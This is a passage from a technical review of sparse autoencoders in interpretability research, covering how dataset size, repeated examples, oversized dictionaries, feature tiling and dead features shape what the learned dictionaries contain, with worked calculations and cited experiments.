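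When Jermyn trained networks with different rates of weight decay, the jump in feature dimensionality stayed at the same dataset size, which counts against the weight-decay explanation. Jermyn then varied the probability p that a feature is present and plotted the results against Np, the expected number of times the feature appears in the dataset. The jumps lined up at an Np of roughly ten.

For a feature of frequency p, this gives a rule of thumb:

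N ≈ 10/p

A feature present in one of every 1,000 examples needs about 10,000 examples, and a feature present in one of every 100,000 needs about a million. By the same ratio, a feature that fires on one token in 10 million, the lower of the two firing rates in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, would need about 100 million tokens.

If all true features are equally common and the dictionary has one feature for each, Np equals firings per feature. In the original set-up, one example per feature gives ten appearances per feature, because each vector has ten active features. The same is true of Hobbhahn's version, which had a tenth as many features, each ten times as common. That replication therefore fits the ten-appearances rule and a rule of one example per feature equally well.

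The figure of ten is rough. The original transition at 5,000 examples corresponds to 5 appearances per feature, and Jermyn's replication at 20,000 corresponds to 20. The count also varies by chance, and a feature expected to appear ten times will appear fewer than five times in about 3 per cent of datasets. For a feature to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least ten times, N has to be about 16/p.

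A more serious limit is that ten appearances did not guarantee that the network would learn a particular feature. All 10,000 features were equally common and passed the threshold together, yet the network learned only five. The rule describes when this network starts to learn any true features, so applying it to one feature among others of very different frequencies is an extrapolation. Jermyn also found that the curves lined up less cleanly in networks with more hidden dimensions, and that the highest feature dimensionalities fell again as datasets grew past the transition.

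The rule also assumes independent examples. In the earlier corpus of 2,000 documents of 500 tokens, a topic found in one document in 1,000 could produce 1,000 firings but would appear in only two documents, well short of ten.

### Repeated examples

Datapoint features can survive in a large dataset if some examples occur more than once. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn true features, with one example appearing five times. The network stored that example and four of the five true features. When several examples were repeated, each displaced a true feature. When more than five were repeated, the network stored five of them and no true features.

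Jermyn explains the threshold by comparing what the network gains from each use of its limited space. Let n be the number of true features and A their typical strength. A feature appears about Np times, so learning it lowers the total loss by roughly ANp. An example has about np active features, so storing one that appears R times lowers the loss by roughly ARnp. The second gain is larger when

R > N/n

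The frequency p cancels out. The argument ignores constant factors, and in Jermyn's experiments the boundary was near R = 0.4 N/n when N/n was large. With 10,000 features and 100,000 examples, the boundary is about four copies. When N/n was small, storing an example took more copies than the formula predicts. The data are noisy, and Jermyn's test of memorisation was rough. It checked whether the repeated example ranked in the top 0.1 per cent by dimensionality.

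Dividing the fitted boundary by N gives R/N = 0.4/n, so the boundary is a threshold on an example's share of the dataset. Collecting more data does not help if the duplicates increase at the same rate, as they may with boilerplate text or standard legal clauses.

Networks can also lose what they learned earlier in training, so examining only the final network can miss it. Near the boundary, some networks stored a repeated example and later lost it. Some networks trained on intermediate-sized datasets without repeats briefly learned true features but lost them by the end of training.

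### Looking for memorised examples in larger networks

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, tried the dimensionality measure on a network with 512 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. In this network, an example may activate shared features as well as one of its own, so Olah searched for the direction that gives each example its highest dimensionality. A few examples scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones. These high-scoring examples tended to be strange-looking digits.

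A high score may mean only that an image is unusual, not that the network has memorised it. In Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, the scores hardly changed between the random starting weights and the end of training, and an untrained network cannot have memorised anything.

Double descent also appears in language models. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates how much information a dataset contains and how much a model can store, and finds that double descent begins when the dataset contains more than the model can store. One explanation it offers is that a model that can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them. Jermyn's weight-decay test counted against a similar explanation in the toy networks, so the transition may have a different cause in language models. The paper's comparison uses total information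 and loss, and does not identify any feature that represents a single example.

### From a narrow layer to a wide dictionary

The toy networks compress 10,000 coordinates into two dimensions, whereas an SAE expands a vector of length d into more than d features. Examples and features in the toy networks have to share those two dimensions, so a datapoint feature is one direction among others in the plane. In an SAE with more features than examples, every example could have its own hidden unit, as in the copying dictionary. The toy networks therefore resemble the model being studied more than the SAE trained on it.

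Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, study a network closer in shape to an SAE, with one hidden ReLU layer, that learns to remove noise from its input. They prove that if there are at least as many hidden units as examples, the training loss has a local minimum in which each example has its own unit and the remaining units are zero. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, its weights contained the five faces. With 10,000 photographs, the weights captured general statistics of the data. If the data contain duplicates, a local minimum can combine units that store the duplicates with units that describe everything else, much as in Jermyn's experiment.

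The proof requires every pair of distinct examples to have a negative dot product, which is possible for at most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions, or 769 when d is 768. Zhang and colleagues state, however, that similar conclusions hold more generally. Their network also has no sparsity penalty.

They then looked for the same signature in large image generators, because they expected a memorised image to activate a few units very strongly. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the standard deviation of the internal activations was higher for a memorised image than for a novel one 98.7 per cent of the time. This measure is therefore a good detector of memorisation, but a few strong activations do not show that any unit responds to only one image.

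The most direct evidence for sparse dictionaries comes from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note whose results Olah asks readers to treat as very preliminary. It studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Olah trained one to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each coordinate. The transcoder found an exact solution with two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative.

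Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data identical copies of one vector, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that fired on this vector and reproduced it whole. The features for the three separate coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on it. As in the copying dictionary, one active feature replaces several. Olah concludes that a datapoint feature forms in a transcoder only if the data contains repetition and there is pressure towards sparsity. The product of these two factors was found to determine whether one formed.

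The absolute-value function does not treat the repeated vector specially, so this datapoint feature came entirely from the transcoder. A real language model may well have memorised a passage, and then a feature for that passage would describe the model correctly. Finding a datapoint feature in a dictionary does not by itself show whether the model memorised the datapoint or the feature came only from training the dictionary.

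In this toy case, the derivatives can distinguish them. Increasing the first coordinate of the repeated vector should change only the first output, but the datapoint feature changes all three. Adding a penalty for such mismatches removed the datapoint feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

In ordinary text, the inputs that recur most are common words and phrases. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76 per cent of the features it examined were activated by at least one token on its own, and that activation vectors closely resemble those the model produces for the latest token alone. Repetition therefore seems to influence what SAEs learn from language models. But a feature for a common word recurs across thousands of documents, so it is not a datapoint feature in the toy experiments' sense. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Olah ran a direct test, which would involve training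 an SAE on fewer activation vectors than it has features and comparing each feature with each training vector.

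## Synthetic data with known features: duplicated, split and spare features

Researchers choose the true features of synthetic data, so they can check what happens when a dictionary has more features than the data require. A dictionary can be oversized in this sense with any number of training examples.

### Recovering 512 known features

An interim report from 2022 tested whether SAEs find true features. The true features were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Each synthetic vector combined about five of them, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some features were more common than others. The SAEs had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. Data were plentiful, with reportedly about 15 million vectors, or 29,000 per true feature.

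The authors scored each dictionary by its mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature f, this score takes the highest cosine with any learned feature wⱼ, and then averages over the true features:

MMCS = average over f of maxⱼ cos(f, wⱼ)

A score of 1 means that every true feature appears somewhere in the dictionary. Dictionaries of 512 features scored close to 1, and the score fell only slowly as the dictionary grew to 4,096 features.

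MMCS ignores the other 3,584 features of the largest dictionary, and the paper acknowledges that it overlooks redundant copies. Suppose the data have two true features at right angles, and a dictionary contains both of them, a second copy of the first, a mixture halfway between them and a dead feature. Its MMCS is 1. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead scores synthetic recovery by one-to-one matching, which would also give this dictionary a score of 1. Comparing each learned feature with its nearest true one reveals the mixture, which has a cosine of 0.71, but not the extra copy.

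A dictionary feature that memorises a training example also partly matches the true features in that example. If the example combines k true features at right angles and in equal strength, its cosine with each is 1/√k. This is 0.45 for five features and 0.71 for two, so a memorised two-feature example passes the usual threshold of 0.7 without separating the two features.

### Too little data or too little training?

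The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the interim report compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another, on the reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Agreement between dictionaries would therefore suggest that their features were correct. On a language model with 31 million parameters, the MMCS between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4.

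A reader asked whether the reported losses came from training or test data. The reader expected the activations to be noisy, and suspected that fitting the noise could use up many sparse features without an extremely large amount of data. One author replied that the losses came from training data, and strongly suspected that too few data points had caused some of the problems.

The dataset contained about 15 million activation vectors, or about 146 for each of the largest dictionary's 102,400 features, though vectors from the same document were not independent. Training losses cannot show whether the dictionaries overfitted.

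A later replication on an even smaller language model examined whether the large dictionaries were merely undertrained. It found that the average similarity concealed two groups of features, those with a close match in a larger dictionary and those without one. Most features in a 512-feature dictionary had a nearly identical counterpart in larger dictionaries, but most features in a 2,048-feature dictionary had no counterpart in one of 4,096. The best cosine similarities for these unmatched features, around 0.25 to 0.4, were what random directions would give. The 2,048-feature dictionary still had more well-matched features in total than the 512-feature one, so the falling average did not mean that well-matched features had been lost.

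Further training raised the average only slowly, and it was unclear whether the dictionaries would ever converge, but the number of features with a match above 0.9 rose significantly. The replication described this as mixed evidence, and it did not separate the effect of more training steps from that of more distinct examples. It also found that larger dictionaries had seemed to need a stronger L1 penalty because the original code divided the penalty by the number of features.

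### When spare features help

A dictionary larger than the true one is called over-realized. Sulam, You and Zhu (*Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, 2020) found that the extra features can help recover the true ones. They generated noiseless vectors from 70 true features in 50 dimensions, with three active in each vector. They trained on 300 vectors, tested on 1,000 and repeated the experiment 20 times. They used orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that selects active features one at a time, instead of an SAE's encoder.

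As the dictionary grew from 70 features towards 500, the held-out error and the distance from each true feature to its nearest learned one both fell at first. But 300 training examples were too few for the larger dictionaries (only 0.6 per feature at 500 features), and the held-out error eventually rose even though the training fit was perfect.

The distance measure has the same weakness as MMCS. Each true feature appeared in about 13 of the 300 vectors. If the strengths are normally distributed and the true features are roughly at right angles, the absolute cosine between a vector and one of its three features is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest of about 13 such cosines averages 0.92. A dictionary that copied all 300 vectors would therefore appear to recover the true features fairly well. The early improvement is more convincing because the held-out error fell too.

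Sulam and colleagues then looked at the individual features of a 100-feature dictionary trained on 500 vectors. Each was either very close to a true feature or far from all of them, and those close to a true feature were active on more training vectors. Keeping only the 70 most-used features gave a better dictionary than training one with 70 features from the start. A larger dictionary starts with more random guesses, some of which happen to fall near true features. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the results got worse when the researchers retrained from only the starting points of the features they had kept.

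Noise can reverse the benefit. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that with noisy data, a sufficiently oversized dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one while missing some of the true features, even with unlimited data. Suppose each vector contains four true features and the dictionary may use four features per vector. If each learned feature combines two true ones, two learned features can describe the signal and the other two can fit the noise. Because the strengths of the true features vary, the dictionary needs many versions of each pair. For n true features with bounded strengths in d dimensions, the proof uses on the order of n²d learned features. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 4 million for 200 true features in 100 dimensions.

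Much smaller dictionaries had trouble in experiments with 200 true features in 100 dimensions. Each of the 1,000 training vectors had five active features, and each dictionary started from a separate set of sample vectors. When the noise was about as large as the signal, training moved every dictionary with more than 200 features further from the truth than it started. With a tenth as much noise, even a 1,000-feature dictionary recovered the true features almost perfectly.

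That dictionary had only one training example per learned feature, or two counting the vectors used to initialize it. But each true feature appeared about 25 times in the training set, well above the roughly ten appearances at which Jermyn's toy networks began to learn true features. Having few training examples per learned feature therefore doesn't rule out recovery if there are few true features, each appears often enough and there is little noise.

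To keep the dictionary from fitting noise, Chidambaram and colleagues compute the strengths from 90 per cent of each vector's coordinates and train the dictionary to predict the remaining 10 per cent. Fitting noise in the visible coordinates does not help predict the hidden ones, because the noise in each coordinate is independent. This masking improved on the starting dictionary at every oversized width except 1,000, where the dictionary had a feature for every training vector. Masking might work less well on neural activations, whose unexplained part may be correlated across coordinates.

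Interference between overlapping true features can act like noise. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that SAEs that select features by matching pursuit used this interference to improve reconstruction without learning the true features. According to Shi and colleagues, these SAEs had 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, so their dictionaries were too small rather than too large.

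Even a dictionary of exactly the right size can fail to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, compared with two per dimension in the 2022 experiment. Three of the SAE types tested explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings. The good results of 2022 therefore do not hold for every kind of SAE or for much heavier superposition.

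### Covering a circle with features

In all these experiments, each true feature is a single direction. Some concepts in neural networks seem to lie instead on a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. In the simplest case, a circle, four features pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point, because each point lies between two neighbouring directions.

More features can still lower the loss. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle. With more features, each fired on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. They call this tiling the manifold.

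A calculation shows where the gain comes from. Let the circle have radius 1 and let neighbouring features be an angle δ apart. To reconstruct a point at an angle φ from the midpoint between two neighbours, their strengths must add up to cos φ / cos(δ/2). Averaged over the arc, with angles in radians, the total is

average total strength = tan(δ/2) / (δ/2)

The L1 penalty is λ times this total, which can never be less than 1.

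| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Cosine between neighbours | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 1.006 |

Going from 4 to 8 features reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.218λ, while adding 16 more reduces it by only another 0.049λ. These figures assume ideal strengths, which a ReLU encoder can only approximate.

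If a curved feature is very common, adding another tile to it may lower the average loss more than adding the first feature for a rare concept, even if the gain per example is small. Michaud and colleagues model this trade-off by assuming that the i-th most common true feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n tiles is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct true features found grows only as F^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million true ones.

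This problem may be less severe in real dictionaries. When the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension. The encoder's fixed threshold is a likely reason. A feature with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction for a point at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and not at all at distance 0.5, so it can't cover the same narrow arc at every distance. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, but leave open whether real SAEs lose many features to tiling.

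Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a less tidy form of tiling in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The features that represented years responded to particular final digits or carried information about the decade, and their ranges overlapped. Reconstructing a curved concept took many more features than the dimensions it occupied, even with at least 7,600 training tokens per feature.

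The number of active features, k, also mattered in their synthetic tests, which combined 48 known curves, surfaces and line segments in 128 dimensions. With 512 learned features, a small group of features covered each shape best when k was near 4. Smaller values broke the shapes into pieces, and larger values spread them over many redundant features.

### Telling duplicates, splits and tiles apart

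Duplicated features repeat the same direction. Feature splitting divides a broad concept into finer ones, while tiling divides a continuous range that may have no natural boundaries. These categories can overlap. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries trained on the language model GPT-2. A 768-feature dictionary had one feature for weekdays, while a 49,152-feature dictionary had features for individual days, and the broad feature lay close to their average. This is splitting because the days are distinct concepts, but if a model arranges the days around a circle, their features also tile that circle.

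A decoder cosine near 1 suggests that two features are duplicates, but neighbouring tiles can have high cosines too. With 24 features evenly spaced on a circle, each has a cosine above 0.7 with six others. A badly chosen k can also raise cosines throughout the dictionary. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the average absolute cosine between learned features was lowest when k matched the true number of active features.

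The next check is whether the two features fire on the same vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that in two GPT-2 dictionaries, similarity in direction and in firing were closely related for cosines above 0.5. Other dictionaries contain many exceptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that among pairs with closely aligned decoder directions, 21.5 per cent fired at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3 per cent, one feature fired mostly where the other did.

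One of Zhang and Wang's pairs, from a dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M, had a decoder cosine of 0.74. One feature fired 316 times, on words such as "the", and the other fired 57 times, on possessives, but they fired together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its output. Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for features that write nearly the same direction but respond to different contexts. Whether such features count as duplicates depends on whether the researcher cares about the direction or the context.

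Co-firing can also identify tiles that decoder cosine does not. In the Llama dictionaries, Bhalla and colleagues used co-firing to group features for colours, days and temperature by concept, which decoder cosine failed to do, though they tested only three features per concept. Features that cover distant parts of a curve may never fire together, so co-firing far below chance is also evidence of a shared curve.

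The most direct check of whether two features can be merged is to replace them with one and measure the reconstruction error on held-out data. If two features always fire together with equal strength z, a single feature along the sum of their directions reconstructs the same vectors. When the cosine between them is 0.7, merging reduces the total strength from 2z to 1.84z, which also lowers the L1 penalty. For exact duplicates the total stays at 2z, so the L1 penalty does not favor removing them. Under TopK, merging frees one of the k active places.

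Merging the features for Monday and Tuesday should raise the error on both days, because the merged feature cannot distinguish them. For tiles, the increase in error depends on their spacing. Replacing two adjacent tiles out of 24 with one feature halfway between them loses 1.7 per cent of the squared length of a vector along either old direction, if no other feature compensates. With eight tiles, the loss is 15 per cent.

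Bussmann and Leask ran a related test, adding each feature of a 1,536-feature dictionary to a 768-feature one. Reconstruction error fell for 628 of the 657 features that had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It rose for 598 of the 879 that did have one, mostly because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, so adding the feature counted it twice. The error fell for the other 281, so a cosine similarity above 0.7 is not enough to call a feature redundant.

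Spare features can also store combinations of features that occur together only by chance in a small training set. Merging or removing such a spare feature raises the training error but should have little effect on held-out error. More training data should remove these accidental combinations.

| Kind of feature | Decoder cosine | Co-firing | Held-out error after merging | Would more data remove it? |
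|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Near 1 | Usually together; separately if sharded | Almost unchanged if the strengths are preserved | Not reliably, especially under an L1 penalty |
| Finer concept | Often high | Rarely together if the concepts are alternatives | Rises | No; more data can reveal further splits |
| Tile | High for close neighbours | Neighbours together, distant tiles apart | Rises more for widely spaced tiles | No, if tiling lowers the population loss |
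| Accidental combination | Varies | Often alongside its parts, or in place of them | Almost unchanged | Yes, as the coincidence becomes rarer |

With scarce data, the merging test may be inconclusive. A feature that fires on one vector in 100,000 fires only about ten times in a million held-out vectors, so a change in the average error may be too small to detect. Measuring the error only on vectors where either feature fires helps, but ten such vectors still provide little evidence, and even less if they come from the same document.

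## A weather model's dictionary: dead features and the data needed to revive them

Dictionaries trained on real networks often contain dead features, which never fire. These are easy to count, but a high share of them does not necessarily mean there was too little data. A study of a weather model gives unusually detailed figures on how much data it can take to revive dead features.

The model, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and describes the atmosphere at each point with a vector of length 512. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather records, one snapshot every six hours. They trained TopK dictionaries on the resulting 2.39 billion vectors from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers, using each vector only once. The dictionaries had 2,048, 4,096,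 8,192 or 16,384 features, and k ranged from 16 to 256. Even the largest dictionary had about 146,000 examples per feature.

Some of the features were clearly meaningful. In a dictionary of 4,096 features with k = 32, one feature tracked tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48 (a score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms), compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Raising or lowering the feature's strength inside GraphCast made Hurricane Ida stronger or weaker in the forecast.

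### Twenty years to a plateau

The reconstruction loss levelled off only after at least 20 years of weather, which is about 1.2 billion vectors, or roughly 146,000 updates in batches of 8,192. MacMillan and Ouellette note that a different learning rate might change the 20-year figure. No vector appeared twice, so the number of vectors and the number of updates rose together, and the experiment cannot show whether training required more data or more updates. Comparing 20 passes through one year of weather with a single pass through 20 years would separate the two.

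Sparser dictionaries, which have smaller values of k, needed more data to revive dead features. For each dictionary size, the data needed to bring 90 per cent of features alive followed an approximate power law in k, though MacMillan and Ouellette give no exponent. If each feature needed a fixed number of firings, the data required would be proportional to F/k, so halving k would double it.

Some of the sparser runs never reached 90 per cent. The power law excludes these runs, so it describes only the dictionaries that were easier to fill. In the sparser dictionaries, increasing F had no measurable effect on the loss, perhaps because the extra features stayed dead.

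### Billions of vectors, thousands of atmospheric states

The 2.39 billion vectors come from about 58,400 snapshots. Counting each snapshot as one example leaves 29 examples per feature in the smallest dictionary and 3.6 in the largest. The snapshots are also six hours apart, and weather changes little in that time. If, for illustration, we assume that a new state takes five days to develop, the 40 years would contain about 2,900 states. The largest dictionary would then have 0.18 states per feature, so features would outnumber examples.

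Counting each snapshot as one example is too strict for local patterns, because one snapshot contains many separate weather systems. In the labelled data that MacMillan and Ouellette used for cyclones, mesh points without a cyclone outnumbered points with one by about 10,000 to 1. That is about four cyclone points per snapshot, or 240,000 over 40 years. About 80 tropical cyclones form each year, so these points come from some 3,200 storms, or about 75 per storm.

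For slow patterns, even the snapshot count overstates the number of independent examples. Two features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, and the data contain only 40 annual cycles. The mesh, by contrast, appears in every snapshot, and some features responded to its structure instead of the weather.

### How a feature dies

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a feature to die in a TopK dictionary. Its encoder value may be negative on every vector, so the ReLU always sets it to zero, or it may be positive on some vectors but never among the k largest. In both cases, the feature's weights receive no gradient and stop changing.

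Small early differences between features can lead some of them to die. Features in the top k receive updates, which can raise their encoder values and therefore the threshold for entering the top k. A feature just below the threshold then fires less often, receives fewer updates, and may eventually receive none. In an extreme case reported in *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that about 43,000 of 65,536 features in an unstable SAE design died within 500 training steps.

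A small k makes features more likely to die. With k = 16 and 16,384 features, one feature in 1,024 fires on each vector, compared with one in eight when k = 256 and there are 2,048 features.

A dead feature can also revive without special treatment, because other weights keep changing. If higher-ranked features shrink, it may enter the top k. If the shared offset b moves, a negative encoder value may become positive. In synthetic tests by Simon and colleagues, features that had ranked below the top k revived within about 200,000 steps. Features whose encoder values had stayed negative revived much more slowly, because they depended on changes in b.

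### Auxiliary losses and resampling

An auxiliary loss gives dead features a gradient of their own. The GraphCast dictionaries used the version from Gao and colleagues. After the ordinary reconstruction x̂, an error x − x̂ remains. The 512 dead features with the largest encoder values then produce a second reconstruction, ê, whose target is that error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + (1/32)‖(x − x̂) − ê‖

A two-dimensional example shows how this can revive a feature. Let k = 1, and let each feature's encoder row equal its direction. A live feature points along (1, 0), a dead one points along (0.6, 0.8), and the data are (3, 1) and (−1, 0.5). On the vector (3, 1), the encoder values are 3 and 2.6, so only the live feature fires. On (−1, 0.5), they are −1 and −0.2, so neither fires.

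The live feature reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1). The auxiliary loss turns the dead feature towards that error. Once the second coordinate of the dead feature's direction is more than twice the first, its encoder value on (−1, 0.5) becomes positive. The feature then fires on that vector and also receives the ordinary gradient.

In the version that Simon and colleagues tested, a dead feature with a negative encoder value gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. They found that the loss helped mainly by preventing additional features from dying early in training, and did little for those that started negative.

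Resampling is a more direct method that gives a dead feature new weights. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses it when training 4,096 features on a small dataset of 200,000 vectors from the language model Pythia-70M. Every 1,000 steps, the procedure finds the features that fired fewer than five times on the last 256,000 training vectors. It then takes the vector with the largest reconstruction error in the current batch and points each of these features along that error. As described, the rule gives all features reset at the same step the same target, so in an ordinary dictionary they would start as exact duplicates.

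On a small dataset, resampling may create datapoint features like those in Anthropic's toy networks. A reset feature starts in the direction of one training vector. In a large dataset, gradients from other vectors that share part of its pattern soon pull the feature towards what they have in common. A small dataset may contain few such vectors, while the original example returns with every pass, so the feature could come to represent what is specific to that example. This is an inference from the procedure. A direct test would compare each reset feature, at the end of training, with the vector that supplied its direction.

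Mendoza-Smith's settings would remove some of these features. The 256,000-vector window covers the training set about 1.3 times, so a feature that fires on a single vector fires once or twice per window, and the next check resets it. A feature survives only if it fires on about four different vectors or was created in the final reset. Those four vectors can be tokens from the same passage, and the 200,000 training tokens come from only about 1,560 passages, or 0.38 per feature. The rule also removes a true feature whose pattern occurs in only three training vectors.

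### How long a silence counts as dead

The number of dead features also depends on how many vectors the researcher checks. MacMillan and Ouellette call a feature dead if it has not been in the top k for the past 5 million vectors. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, call it dead if it has not fired over 10 million tokens. Mendoza-Smith uses the 256,000-vector window for resampling, but reports a feature as dead if it never fires on 5,000 held-out tokens.

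The table shows how often each rule would label a working but rare feature as dead, assuming independent vectors. A feature that fires on each vector with probability p has a probability of about e^(−pW) of not firing on any of W vectors.

| Rule | Feature that fires on 1 vector in 100,000 | Feature that fires on 1 vector in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No firing in 10 million | almost never | 0.005% |
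| No firing in 5 million | almost never | 0.7% |
| Fewer than 5 firings in 256,000 | 88% | almost always |
| No firing in 5,000 | 95% | 99.5% |

The GraphCast setting's window of 5 million vectors is longer than many small datasets. Mendoza-Smith's entire training run processed 1.28 million vectors, counting repeats, so the auxiliary loss would never have switched on with that window. Repeating the 200,000 training vectors 25 times would fill the window but add no new examples of rare patterns.

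In GraphCast, 5 million vectors come from 122 snapshots, which cover one month of weather. If the training data were in chronological order, a feature for a winter pattern could count as dead every summer. MacMillan and Ouellette do not describe the order of the data.

### Dead features with plenty of data

With identical SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They trace the difference to activation outliers, which here are coordinates with a large, nearly constant value on every input. Let μ be the average activation vector. A feature with encoder row w and a threshold of zero then has the value

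w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If one coordinate is always near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate contributes about −10, so the feature hardly ever fires, while a weight of +0.01 contributes about +10, so it fires on almost every input.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, the share of features that start with negative values on all N vectors is

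Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is the largest fluctuation to expect among N vectors, in standard deviations. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. At γ = 15, roughly the AlphaFold3 value, the formula gives 39 per cent. With 10 million vectors, C rises to 5.2 and the share falls only to 36 per cent. A hundred times more data would therefore rescue very few of these features at the start of training.

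Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted initial death rates well. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features with permanently negative values and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k. Training can correct the problem by moving b towards μ, but slowly. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

The remedy is to start b at the centre of the data. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, ordinary training left about 75 per cent of features dead, the auxiliary loss left about 25 per cent dead, and centring left almost none. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred one of 8,192 features (73).

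GraphCast may have had a similar problem. In preliminary trials with an L1 penalty, MacMillan and Ouellette found that a small set of features fired on every example, as one would expect with an uncentred mean. They do not report γ, so this explanation is a guess.

Low-rank activations can kill features even after centring. If the data vary mostly along a few directions, a feature that starts in a random direction points largely where the data vary little, so its encoder values stay small and rarely reach the top k. Wang and colleagues use the effective rank to measure how concentrated the variation is. The singular values of the centred data give the spread along each principal direction. Dividing each by their sum gives its share, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and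 0.01 give about 1.2.

In several language models, the outputs of attention layers had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of their dimension, compared with about 90 per cent for the other activations tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations with a lower effective rank had more dead features. Wang and colleagues then initialised the features in the subspace where the data vary most and used a different optimiser. Together, these changes reduced the share of dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent in a dictionary of a million features, but the combined figure does not show how much each change contributed.

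The number of dead features also depends on how the encoder scores features. The usual score is the length of the encoder row times the length of the activation vector times the cosine between them. A feature whose row has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 therefore ties with one whose row has length 1 and a cosine of 1. Naihin and Stambler trained dictionaries on 50 million tokens from the language model Qwen3-8B, apparently without an auxiliary loss. With the usual score, 77.4 per cent of 16,384 features were dead, and tripling the width raised the share to 89.4 per cent. With a score based mainly on the cosine, 28.2 per cent were dead at the smaller width and the same number of tokens.

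Further tests suggest that the length of the encoder rows causes features to die. The length of an input vector does not affect which features are selected, because the k largest scores are chosen separately for each vector and its length multiplies them all equally. In a variant of TopK that selects by absolute value, fixing all encoder rows at length 1 cut the share of dead features from 92.4 per cent to zero. With ordinary TopK, the share fell only from 91.7 to 80.5 per cent, so row length does not fully explain the dead features there.

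### Reading a dead rate

Dictionaries with more data per feature do not reliably have fewer dead features. The first row of the table comes from Mendoza-Smith and the others from Naihin and Stambler, and all rows use the usual score.

| Dictionary | Revival method | Examples per feature | Firings per feature | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 features, k = 64 | Resampling | 49 | 3,125 | 0.6% |
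| 49,152 features, k = 80 | Apparently none | 1,017 | 81,000 | 89.4% |
| 49,152 features, k = 240 | Apparently none | 1,017 | 244,000 | 31.2% |
| 16,384 features, k = 80 | Apparently none | 3,052 | 244,000 | 77.4% |
| 65,536 features, k = 80 | Auxiliary loss | 7,629 | 610,000 | 0.0% |

The models, layers and rules for counting dead features differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the dictionary with the least data had almost no dead features, and in two dictionaries with the same number of firings per feature, 31 and 77 per cent of the features were dead.

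A shortage of data makes dead features unavoidable only when it is extreme. N vectors with k active features each can activate at most Nk different features, so a dictionary of F features must have some dead ones if N is below F/k, which is 256 vectors for 16,384 features and k = 64. Above that number, scarce data can still contribute to dead features, as in the copying dictionary, which needs only one feature per example and leaves the rest unused. To show that scarcity is the cause, a researcher would have to add distinct vectors while keeping the recipe, the number of updates and the counting window fixed, and find that the dead rate falls.

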